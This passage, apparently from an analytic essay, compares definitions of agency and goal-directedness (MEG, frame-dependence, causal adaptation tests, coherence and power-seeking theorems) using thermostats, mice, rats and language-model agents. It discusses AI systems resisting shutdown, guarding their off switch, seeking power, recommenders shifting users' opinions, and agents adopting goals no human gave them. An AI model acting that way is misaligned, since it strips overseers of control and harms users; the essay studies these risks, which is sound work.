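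To calculate it, we need to know what the goal predicts, which is difficult because a system can pursue a goal well or badly. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that a system could achieve. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other way, which adds the fewest further assumptions. If Π_U is the set of all these policies for a utility function U, the score of a policy π is

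MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ ( ln π′(D | what the system observes) − ln(1/n) ) ].

Here, D is a decision with n options, and the sum covers all the system's decisions. E_π is the average over what the system does. The formula finds the policy π′ that best predicts the system and subtracts the score of a random guess from that policy's score.

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a short corridor and sees cheese at one end. It moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best prediction is a policy that moves towards the cheese with the same probability. Its average score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, the same sum as for the rain forecast in the argument about pure predictors. A random guess scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

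A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues accept the equal scores for the first two mice because they want to measure how unlikely the result is to be an accident, though they mention that the score could be made negative for a mouse that avoids the cheese.

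MacDermott and colleagues don't apply MEG to a thermostat, but the same calculation works. Suppose the room is equally likely to be cold or warm, and only the right heating setting makes it comfortable. A working thermostat always chooses correctly, so it scores 0.69, as high as the perfect mouse. Scores also add up over decisions. A thermostat that makes 1,000 such choices would score 693, while a chess player who finds the single best move among 30 options 40 times would score 40 × ln 30 ≈ 136. The thermostat can score higher because MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed and not random, rather than as a measure of sophistication. A thermostat that is right 1,000 times in a row provides a lot of that evidence.

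The score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve by chance. One experiment used optimal policies for a small grid with a cliff along one edge. The score was 37.8 when only one square counted as the goal, 16.8 with three goal squares, and 18.9 with four. When the score was based on whichever goal fitted the policy best, it stayed between about 32 and 35. The policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted them better than the actual one did.

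A tester therefore has to choose carefully which outcomes to measure. If the outcomes are the system's own actions, any system that always responds the same way to the same input can get the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. This is why MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. A system could also get a low score despite being strongly directed towards something that nobody thought to measure.

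They also prove that if a system can affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. A system that aims at next week's state of the world must therefore also look goal-directed towards tomorrow's. This helps safety testers because they don't have to wait for the final result. But it also means they can't tell from a high score whether the system wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else.

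### What the observer has to choose

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can avoid choices like these. They start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer can judge each of these conditions only after making some further choice, and they call the full set of choices a reference frame.

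| Condition | What the observer has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | What counts as part of the system | A person exploring with a stick, which could be part of the person or of the surroundings |
| Source of action | Which causes to include in the model | A wall that falls over when a wrecking ball hits it, compared with a bird that flaps its wings |
| Goal | What makes a goal meaningful | A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees, and so "aims" at 20 degrees |
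| Adaptation | Which changes in behaviour count | A policy that responds differently to different inputs but never changes its responses |

The thermostat and its furnace have already illustrated the boundary problem, since one bit of memory could belong to either. The argument about goals is probably the strongest. A utility function that assigns zero to every outcome makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with anything a system does. An observer needs another principle to rule it out, such as preferring goals that are simple or that give useful predictions.

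Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that there is often more than one plausible frame, not that all frames are equally good. They leave open how to choose a frame and suggest predictive power as a possible principle, which would bring us back to Dennett's view. They also describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

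*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Its best argument is about how precisely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. All three goals predict the same run through the maze, but their predictions differ if someone swaps the cheese for bread.

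Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other examples are less convincing. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that contains none, so moving at random is as good as any other strategy. The mouse's MEG score is 0. They object that 0 is also the highest possible score in this grid, so every behaviour is equally directed towards the cheese. But a score of 0 only means that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal, which is reasonable when nothing the mouse does can get it any cheese.

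They are also sceptical about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance, which suggests that networks can encode the same task in many different ways. But these networks were linear and very simple, so the result is weak evidence about what researchers could find in larger ones.

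### Whether a safety rule can depend on the observer

A safety requirement should give the same result whoever applies it. If a system can count as an agent in one frame and not in another, a company could choose the frame that makes its product look harmless, for example by testing a language model without its loop and tools. Two honest inspectors could also disagree, as they would about the triangle that changed direction if only one of them allowed that its goal might change.

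Dennett considered an extreme version of this problem, raised by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians are so good at physics that they can predict everything people do from the motions of particles. They would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer doesn't need it to predict a thermostat. We might then seem to have beliefs only from the point of view of observers less clever than the Martians.

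Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers as he dials. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, and the Martians would not see what those ways have in common. In another example, a woman answers the phone, and we hear her tell her husband to pick up some wine on his way home with his boss. We can predict that within an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. We are free to take the intentional stance or not, but Dennett says the facts about how well it works are "perfectly objective".

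This suggests the best reply to the worry about safety rules. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, since a parked car is moving very fast relative to the sun. Speed limits work because everyone measures speed relative to the road. A regulator could fix the frame for agency in the same way. It might define the system to include its loop and tools, count the commands the system issues as its actions, and choose whether it is still running an hour later as the outcome to measure. The regulator could then limit how well the goal of staying switched on predicts those commands in a standard set of tests. Two inspectors who followed the rule would get the same answer, apart from measurement error. Even Rajcic and Søgaard are open to such measures if researchers state their assumptions clearly and use the measures only where they are appropriate.

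The regulator would still have to choose a suitable frame, but this dependence on an observer is manageable because the feared harm gives some guidance. A regulator worried that a system will resist being shut down should measure what happens to the off switch, while one worried about fraud should focus more on the flow of money.

It is harder to know whether the result will hold in untested conditions. MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG describes behaviour only under the measured conditions, and that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations. A thermostat gets a perfect score for keeping a room comfortable, but it won't look for another heater if the first one breaks. Zachary Kenton and colleagues object that a system's behaviour can fit a goal by accident. The instrumental convergence argument requires that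 a system would find new ways to reach its goal, and we may not be able to infer this from how well the goal predicts its behaviour in tests.

Commenters on *grokking the intentional stance*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, disagree about how serious this is. One accepts the intentional stance as an explanation of the human concept of agency but says that arguments about AI risk need something else, such as evidence about a system's mechanism. Another suggests in reply that a goal should count only if it continues to predict behaviour in new conditions. This test would exclude many accidental fits, but the same commenter admits that a prediction that generalises well probably has to reflect what causes the behaviour. Relying on the test would therefore require further assumptions about the mechanism, which the intentional stance had seemed to make unnecessary.

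### Verdict on the four test systems

Dennett says directly that the thermostat is a borderline case on this view, as do Orseau and colleagues. The thermostat's perfect MEG score is inferred from the definition of MEG.

The frozen game-playing policy clearly counts as an agent. Orseau and colleagues say this of AlphaGo's policy network used without search, which is almost exactly the same system, and they do so without asking whether anything inside the network looks ahead.

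*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the intentional stance is the best available tool for explaining the behaviour of large language models. That would make the chatbot that answers one message an agent, since people can predict its reply far better from the goal of answering the question than from its weights. MEG would support this only if the tester measured something beyond the text, such as whether the reader follows the advice, and a single message would provide little evidence of that.

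We have to infer whether the language-model agent with tools qualifies, but it is probably the clearest case after the game-playing policy. If a user asks it to fix a bug, the goal of fixing the bug predicts hundreds of different commands that no short input-output rule would cover, so the agent would also pass Bennett's test. Its commands change files and other things that a tester can measure. MacDermott and colleagues point out that when a system takes its goal from an instruction, the measurement has to include the instruction as well as the result. Otherwise, an agent that fixes a bug for one user and deletes a file for another might seem to have no consistent goal, even though it did what each user asked.

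## The case for calling a system an agent when it would adapt to changed consequences

A system can fit a goal by accident, which is a problem for any definition of an agent that only considers how well the goal predicts what the system does. Suppose a rock rolls into a pipe and happens to be the right size to block it. The goal of stopping the water fits the rock, but the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) uses this example to argue for a different test, in which, roughly, a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

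A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes this test. If its customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would probably change its price. The price depends on the effect the firm expects it to have, whereas nothing about the rock depends on how its size will affect the water. Kenton and colleagues say that Orseau and colleagues' method could wrongly count the rock as an agent, because the method considers only what a system actually does.

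### The mouse on the ice

The main example in the paper is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, so the two choices are worth

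right: (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70

left: (0.75 × 0.1) + (0.25 × 0.9) = 0.30.

The mouse should go right. If someone changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two values swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. The mouse should also go left if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. If both changes happen, they cancel out and the mouse should still go right.

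| Chance of ending up where it chose | Cheese on the right with probability 0.9 | Cheese on the right with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Right 0.70, left 0.30 | Right 0.30, left 0.70 |
| 0.25 | Right 0.30, left 0.70 | Right 0.70, left 0.30 |

If p is the chance that the mouse ends up where it chose and q is the chance that the cheese is on the right, going right is better than going left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1). A tester has to change p or q enough to reverse the sign of this difference. If p were 0.75 and q fell only from 0.9 to 0.6, going right would still be worth 0.55 and going left 0.45. The mouse would keep going right, and the tester might wrongly conclude that it can't adapt.

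### Finding the agent by experiment

Kenton and colleagues turn the test into a procedure that people can use without knowing in advance who is deciding or what they want. The procedure uses object-level variables, which describe what happens on one occasion, and pairs each with a mechanism variable, which describes how it comes about.

| Object-level variable | Its mechanism variable |
|---|---|
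| Whether the mouse chooses left or right | The mouse's rule for choosing |
| Where the mouse ends up | How often it slips |
| Whether it gets the cheese | How likely the cheese is to be on each side |

Moving the mouse to the left square after it has chosen changes where it ends up in that trial, but the mouse can't adapt its choice. Making the ice rougher for every trial changes a mechanism, which the mouse can learn about. The experimenter would therefore put the mouse in the corridor many times, wait for its behaviour to settle, and compare its rule for choosing before and after the change.

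The procedure then works as follows:

1. Take two variables, hold all the others fixed, change one and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow from the first to the second. Do this for every pair. The mouse's rule for choosing gets one arrow from the ice and one from the location of the cheese.
2. For each arrow between mechanisms, stop the first object-level variable from affecting anything else and test again. If the mouse's position made no difference to whether it got the cheese, it would no longer adapt to the ice. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so the mouse would still adapt to the location of the cheese.
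3. Stop the second object-level variable from affecting anything else. If the mouse's choice didn't influence where it went, it would have no reason to adapt to the location of the cheese either. An arrow is "terminal" if the response survives step 2 and disappears in step 3.
4. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a goal if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism. Decisions and goals that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

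In the example, the choice is a decision, the cheese is the goal, and the mouse's position is only a means to it. MacDermott and colleagues' score couldn't capture this distinction.

### What the procedure assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure identifies the right decisions and goals under five assumptions, which are roughly that:

- each agent can affect its own goal through its decisions, and no two agents share a goal
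- every agent does the best it can in every situation, including after each change the experimenter makes
- an agent with several equally good options picks between them in a fixed order, so it never switches for no reason
- only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects
- the experimenter can set each mechanism to any rule.

No real mouse satisfies the second assumption. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds the decisions that exist but may also report some that don't. The first assumption fails when a robot assistant has the same goal as the person it helps, and the procedure then treats the two as one agent.

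In a comment on zac_kenton's forum summary *Discovering Agents* (2022), Ryan Carey objects that physical systems do not come neatly divided into mechanisms and objects. He asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubts that such questions have right answers. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replies that repeating the same situation many times gives a natural division. Whatever varies between trials is object-level, and the stable pattern behind it is the mechanism. This works for a mouse in a corridor but is harder to apply to events that happen only once.

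The experiments could also take far too long. Kenton, posting as zac_kenton, estimates that the work grows with the square of the number of variables. That seems to count only the pairs of variables, but the procedure as written also tries every combination of settings for the other variables. With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are 380 ordered pairs and 262,144 combinations for each. Everitt isn't very worried about this. He says the research is mainly valuable because someone could run the experiment in principle, which makes arguments about agents more precise.

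The choice of variables also affects the answer. In another example from the paper, an engineer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are either correct or not. Three people who model different parts of this process get different answers.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct readings | Blueprint | Correct readings |
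| Thermometer, correct readings | Thermometer | Correct readings |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

Kenton and colleagues find all three results reasonable. In the second, "thermometer" stands for somebody's decision to make that kind of thermometer, but a reader who forgot about the missing blueprint might think the thermometer itself was deciding something. Abel and colleagues later described this kind of dependence on a frame.

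### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. When the room is too cold, the thermostat still turns the heater on, and it keeps the heater on as the room gets colder. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt, Kenton and colleagues conclude that it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have reversed the thermostat's rules. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat together with the process that created it (design, training or evolution) is an agent.

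If an agent is a system that would adapt when its actions had different consequences, most policies trained by reinforcement learning are not agents by themselves. A frozen policy keeps doing what it learned even after its actions start having different effects. Training it again under the new conditions would produce a different policy, so the training process and the policy together are an agent.

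Roman Leventov, in a critique of the LessWrong version of *Discovering Agents*, says most readers think of an agent as a physical object, so it will seem odd to call an object plus the process that made it an agent. He suggests a less loaded word, such as "consequentialist". The test may also include too much. If a plumber chooses a rock to block a pipe, the rock and the plumber together would pass, and so would almost any manufactured object together with its manufacturer.

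Everitt says that a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers and that a spinal reflex reflects a decision by evolution. He would like to distinguish these from "proper agents", which are agents in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but ants probably would not. He calls his ideas about this distinction half-developed.

A proper agent has to adapt once it knows about a change, but the line between informing a system and rebuilding it isn't always clear. We can inform a person by telling them that the heater now cools. The textbook's planning vacuum cleaner would stop sucking if its model showed that sucking now spread dirt, while the reflex cleaner would keep sucking until someone rewrote its rules. But if the planner can't update its own model, a programmer has to do it, and that might count as either informing the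 planner or rebuilding it.

### Where to look for failures

If much of a system's goal-directedness comes from the process that created it, safety researchers should examine that process as well as the system. MCAS, for example, kept pushing the aircraft's nose down in response to a false sensor reading, even though this no longer made the aircraft safer. Boeing changed the rule after the crashes, so Boeing and MCAS together did adapt, though far too slowly. *Agency from a causal perspective* suggests measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts. It borrows a ranking from Dennett, in which some agents adapt only by evolving, while others can also learn from experience, plan, or learn from others.

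Kenton and colleagues also give an example of how a safety argument can fail if we ignore where part of a system came from. Researchers worry that a recommender system might push people towards extreme views because that would make their clicks easier to predict. In 2021, Everitt and others proposed rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions. Since actual clicks would not count, the recommender should gain nothing by changing users' opinions.

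But developers often build such a model from past clicks, which reflect how people reacted to earlier recommendations. If people's opinions had shifted differently, the model would make different predictions, and training would produce a different recommender. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the system is influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. The proposal could still work if the developers derived the predictions in some other way. The original diagram left out how the developers got the model, so it did not distinguish these two cases.

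Examining only part of a system can be misleading too. In a common training design, a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring and an "actor" picks the action the critic rates highest. Together, they influence the world to get more reward. Someone who treats the critic as the only agent could miss this, because the critic is trained only to predict reward accurately.

### Rats that keep pressing the lever

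Psychologists developed similar tests decades earlier to find out whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome or out of habit. In these tests, an individual animal must adapt using what it already knows, without evolution or further training. Everitt expects something close to this of a proper agent.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned, and a control group an aversion to the free food. Finally, they let both groups press the lever, which no longer produced food. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group. Later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so a stronger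 aversion in one group did not explain the difference.

The rats got no food in the final test, so they could not learn from new experience that pressing now led to something unpleasant. To press less, they had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had separately learned about the food. A rat that had only learned to press whenever it saw the lever would have had no reason to press less.

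*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes another test, used by Balleine and Dickinson, that weakens the link between the action and the outcome. After an animal has learned to press for food, the experimenter provides the same food whether or not it presses, and the animal presses less. Making the food unpleasant is like moving the cheese in the mouse example, because the same result is now worth less. Providing free food is like making the ice so slippery that the mouse is equally likely to end up on either side whatever it chooses, so both choices are worth 0.50.

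Animals that fail the devaluation test keep working for food they would refuse to eat. Long practice often produces such habits, but *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) argues that the amount of practice isn't all that matters. Bouton's laboratory trained rats to press a lever for pellets during a 30-second tone. The first press after a random interval, averaging 30 seconds, produced a pellet, so about half of the tones ended without one. The rats had 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, yet they still pressed less after the researchers gave them an aversion to the pellets. Other training methods can produce a habit in about 360 rewarded presses.

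The researchers then compared this schedule with one in which rats could earn a pellet in every tone, while keeping the total number of rewards the same. The rats that could count on a pellet formed a habit and pressed just as much after the aversion, but the others did not. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. He also reports that unexpected rewards or new surroundings can make a habit goal-directed again. A rat that fails the test in one cage may pass it in another, so the result applies only to an action in particular conditions.

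An animal that fails a devaluation test may still be able to adapt. According to *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their lever pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets while less hungry. They apparently had to learn that the food was worth less to them in that state before they would press less. The amount of practice also doesn't reliably predict whether an animal will adapt. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats were insensitive to devaluation after two and eight sessions, sensitive after 16, and insensitive again after 31.

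A system can also pass the devaluation test without planning. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that it could store which situations usually follow each action and look up what those situations are now worth. Such a system would stop pressing a lever for food it disliked, but its stored predictions would be wrong if the lever started leading somewhere else. To distinguish it from a planner, researchers have to change what the results are worth and also what actions lead to, as Kenton and colleagues' definition requires.

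### Adapting without retraining

A language model's weights, the numbers that training sets, usually stay fixed while people use it, as in a frozen game-playing policy, which fails the test. However, *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) points out that the model's replies also depend on its context, the text it has been given. For an agent with tools, this includes a record of what it did and what happened next. If a command starts doing the opposite of what it did before, the agent can read the result and stop using the command. Miehling and colleagues, whose idea of functional agency is based on Kenton and colleagues' definition, count this as adaptation even though no weights change.

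Whether the model's policy has changed depends on what "policy" means. In the strict sense, it is a fixed rule that maps everything the model has read to its next command, and the rule has only received a longer input. In a looser sense, the policy is what the agent is currently disposed to do in a given situation, which has changed. Kenton and colleagues explain mechanisms by imagining that the mouse adapts only between trials, so it matters whether a trial is a whole task or a single command. Leventov criticises the assumption that mechanisms stay fixed during a trial, because people and other reflective agents can switch policy after a single event.

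The looser reading seems better for safety purposes. The strict one is hard to apply consistently, because we could also describe a person as a fixed rule that maps a lifetime of experience to actions. The looser reading still excludes the thermostat, which turns the heater on at 18 degrees even if doing so has repeatedly made the room colder.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) runs almost the right test on agents that work through a computer's command line. It takes a task that an agent has completed and, without telling the agent, makes an assumption behind its strategy false while leaving the task solvable. If the agent then fails, it could have missed the change, or it could have noticed but been unable to find another strategy. Only the second would count against it under Kenton and colleagues' definition. A tester could separate the two by running the task again and telling the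 agent about the change.

Reversals like the heater that cools seem particularly hard to notice. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), the rules of an environment change partway through. Some factors stop mattering, others take their place, and the effect of another factor reverses. In 17.7% of episodes, agents identified both replacements but missed the reversal, while the opposite happened in only 4.1%. *AdaExploreBench* attributes such failures largely to assumptions that the agents never questioned.

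Adapting in context can still be more useful than retraining. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared several methods on 109 tasks with one fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Letting the model learn from experience kept in its context produced a larger gain than any other single method, including those that updated its weights. However, the agents often failed to inspect the particular task or verify their work. This looks a little like a habit, but it would take something like a devaluation test to tell. Adding a form of reinforcement learning helped restore the checks.

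It also matters where the adaptation is stored. Schulz and Scheuber describe a "fresh start", a new conversation with nothing carried over, which removes changes stored in the context but not those stored in the weights. A system may write itself a memory file that it reads at the start of each conversation. Changes recorded there persist until someone deletes the file, so an inspector who tests the model without the file could miss them.

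### Verdict on the four test systems

Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent only when it is taken together with the process that created it. They say the same of most policies trained by reinforcement learning, which covers the frozen game-playing policy. If the rules of chess changed so that checkmate lost the game, the policy would keep playing for checkmate until someone retrained it.

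We have to infer whether the chatbot that answers one message counts as an agent, and the answer depends on the message. A user could say that a program will do the opposite of whatever the chatbot recommends. If the chatbot then recommends the opposite of what it otherwise would, it has adapted to a change in what its answer will cause. It could not discover such a change by itself, because it receives no information about what happens after it replies.

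The language-model agent with tools can see the results of its actions, so it has the best claim of the four to be an agent even without counting its creation process. This verdict is also inferred, and it requires the looser reading of "policy". The system may adapt to some changes but not others, like the agents that noticed replacements but missed reversals. A tester would therefore need to try changes relevant to the feared harm, such as blocking the system's usual way of completing a task and seeing what it tries next.

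## Whether a loose definition empties the safety argument

The five accounts differ in how many systems they count as agents, and the looser ones create a problem for safety arguments. If nearly everything is an agent with a goal, the claim that such agents resist shutdown is either false or has no content. A short construction in decision theory makes this problem exact by assigning a goal to anything that behaves, including a thermostat.

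### A utility function for every behaviour

Any deterministic policy, meaning one that fixes a single action for each history of inputs and earlier actions, maximises expected utility under some utility function. One such function assigns a complete history 1 if every action in it is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. A system that follows the policy always produces a history worth 1, so its expected utility is 1, the highest possible.

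Suppose a thermostat takes three readings, and turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. If the readings are cold, cold and warm, there are 2³ = 8 possible sequences of actions. A utility function assigns 1 to the sequence on, on, off and 0 to the other seven. For every other series of readings, it likewise assigns 1 to the sequence the thermostat produces and 0 to the rest. The thermostat therefore maximises expected utility perfectly under this utility function.

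Suppose someone unplugs the thermostat after the second reading. The history is shorter, but both actions in it followed the rule, so its utility is still 1. If the thermostat had a robot arm and used it to guard the plug, it would break its rule and the utility would be 0. But a second thermostat, whose rule includes pushing hands away from the plug, also maximises a utility function of this kind. Someone who knows only that a device maximises expected utility can't tell which of the two thermostats it is, or whether it will try to get a second heater. They could write down its utility function only if they already knew everything it would do.

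In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah published a version that gives 1 point for each prescribed action, not for the whole history. This makes a difference when a system can be switched off. Suppose the thermostat with an arm is due to take ten readings, but someone will unplug it after the third step unless it spends that step guarding the plug. Following its rule earns it 3 points. Guarding the plug earns it 9, with 2 before that step and 7 after it. A planner with this utility function would guard the plug, but the thermostat would not, so it no longer maximises the function. After a commenter raised this problem, Shah replied that he had been assuming a process that never ends. The example also shows that a utility function that is harmless as a description of a device can be dangerous as a planner's goal.

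### What the coherence theorems leave open

Shah used the construction against a popular argument about advanced AI. The argument starts from coherence theorems, according to which a system whose choices break certain rules can end up worse off by its own standards, like Omohundro's traveller who pays to go round in a circle. In the best known of these, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a system's choices between gambles follow a few rules, those choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. A very capable system would presumably fix any flaw that people could spot, so it would look to us like a maximiser of expected utility. The conclusion is that it will pursue a goal, and will therefore seek resources and resist shutdown.

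Shah rejects the last step. *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, a reply on LessWrong, sums up his reasoning in two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviours are goal-directed. So a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. The reply accepts this logic but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

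The theorem does little to constrain what a system will prefer. Listing a system's choice from every pair of ten possible outcomes takes 45 entries, but if the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten is enough. Including gambles makes the number of choices infinite, but if they follow von Neumann and Morgenstern's rules, ten numbers can summarise them all, and those numbers can be anything. Shah points out that in a world without chance, most of the rules would have nothing to apply to, leaving only transitivity. Nobody would expect an AI to take over the world just because its preferences among apples, bananas and cherries are transitive.

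In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace defends a version of the argument, but she writes that a concept of goal-directedness that fits any behaviour cannot imply that AI is dangerous, because not all behaviour endangers humanity. The textbook definition of an agent, which covers both dangerous and harmless systems, does not imply danger either.

Shah thought people would probably build goal-directed systems, and objected only to the claim that a theorem had proved they would. He did not conclude that AI is safe.

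### Testing the replies on a thermostat

Some critics reply that the trivial utility function shouldn't count because it rewards actions, and utilities should depend only on the state of the world. We can test this restriction on a thermostat that turns on a heater when the room is cold. Let w be the utility of a warm room and c the utility of a cold one. If the heater warms the air, a utility maximiser would turn it on only if w ≥ c. If someone rewires the heater to cool the air, the thermostat still turns it on, but a maximiser that knew about the wiring would do so only if c ≥ w. A utility function over temperatures can therefore fit the thermostat in both cases only if it gives warm and cold rooms the same utility.

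Restricting preferences to states of the world gives the claim some content, and the thermostat is then not a maximiser in any interesting sense. But anyone who uses this reply has to explain why an advanced AI would care only about states of the world. One commenter therefore divides the argument into two claims, that outcomes matter to the system and that, if they do, a highly competent system will show instrumental convergence. The coherence theorems do not establish the first claim. The restriction also excludes some things people care about, such as whether someone kept a promise, which a snapshot of the world may not show.

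Another reply is to count only simple goals. For a large system with no pattern in its behaviour, the trivial utility function would be an enormous list of what to do in every situation. Shah himself expects that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because the function would have to be fairly simple. This reply works for AlphaGo's policy network, which Orseau and colleagues point out is easier to describe by its goal than by its weights. It doesn't work for the thermostat, whose trivial utility function is short because its rule is short, and "keep twitching" is also a simple goal. Simplicity excludes such cases only if we also require the goal to be about outcomes.

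The remaining reply is that training should remove strange preferences about actions from advanced systems, even though the theorem permits them. A developer who trains a system by grading later outcomes will give low grades to strategies that run in circles. Grace similarly claims that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* distinguishes this force from logical necessity, since systems may tend to become more coherent even though coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

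No such force acts on an ordinary thermostat. The factory sets its rule, and nothing then changes that rule in response to the room's temperature. The reply is therefore right about the thermostat, but its conclusion depends on how people train a system. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results probably pushes a system towards pursuing outcomes. But Ngo argued in 2020 that agency would not arise without selection for it. The reply needs too many qualifications to be a theorem, but it is a reasonable empirical argument.

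### Why most goals favour staying on

The trivial construction shows that some utility function fits any behaviour. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask how many goals would favour keeping power. They use Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states, each action sets the probabilities of the next state, and a reward function gives every state a number. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In a state s, it is

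POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. R(s) is the reward for already being in s. The formula subtracts it because the agent has no control over it. E is the average over many possible reward functions.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is the average reward, ½. An agent that can always choose between two states gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages ⅔. An agent that can choose among nine states and stay in any of them has a power of 9/10.

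The main result is that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries. "Most" means that if you take any reward function and rearrange its values among the states in every possible way, the majority of the resulting functions favour keeping options open. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give an example from Pac-Man, in which the player can die at once or survive to eat either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Surviving is best in four of them and dying is best in two.

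The theorem avoids triviality by attaching rewards to states rather than to actions. Turner and Tadepalli show why this matters with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, allowing the player five actions (up, down, left, right and jump). Suppose the player will die unless it starts by going down a ladder. If the reward depends only on the first action, then for every reward function that makes "down" best, four variants make another action best, so most reward functions favour death. If the reward depends on where the player ends up, most favour going down the ladder, because the player can reach many more outcomes alive than dead. The trivial utility function attaches rewards to actions, so it can't be used to predict survival.

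The theorem applies only to optimal policies, and a thermostat's rule need not be optimal for any nontrivial reward function. Also, what holds for most reward functions isn't necessarily likely in practice, because designers do not pick reward functions at random.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that discussions of instrumental convergence conflate three claims. The weakest is that certain aims, such as gaining power, would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those aims. The strongest is that they are likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

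The bank example is consistent with the theorem. A reward function can include everything an agent cares about, so Turner and colleagues' count includes reward functions that rule out robbery. The disagreement is about how often training will produce something like them, which counting reward functions can't settle.

Thorstad finds the word "misaligned" similarly loose. On common definitions, an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned. A misaligned AI would be a catastrophic threat only if it gave far too little weight to human disempowerment, or valued something else enough to outweigh it. He doubts this will happen, partly because language models understand moral reasons. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused. But a chatbot's answer is weak evidence about what an agent would do.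 The agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, took up a goal that no human had given them.

### A thermostat with a dial

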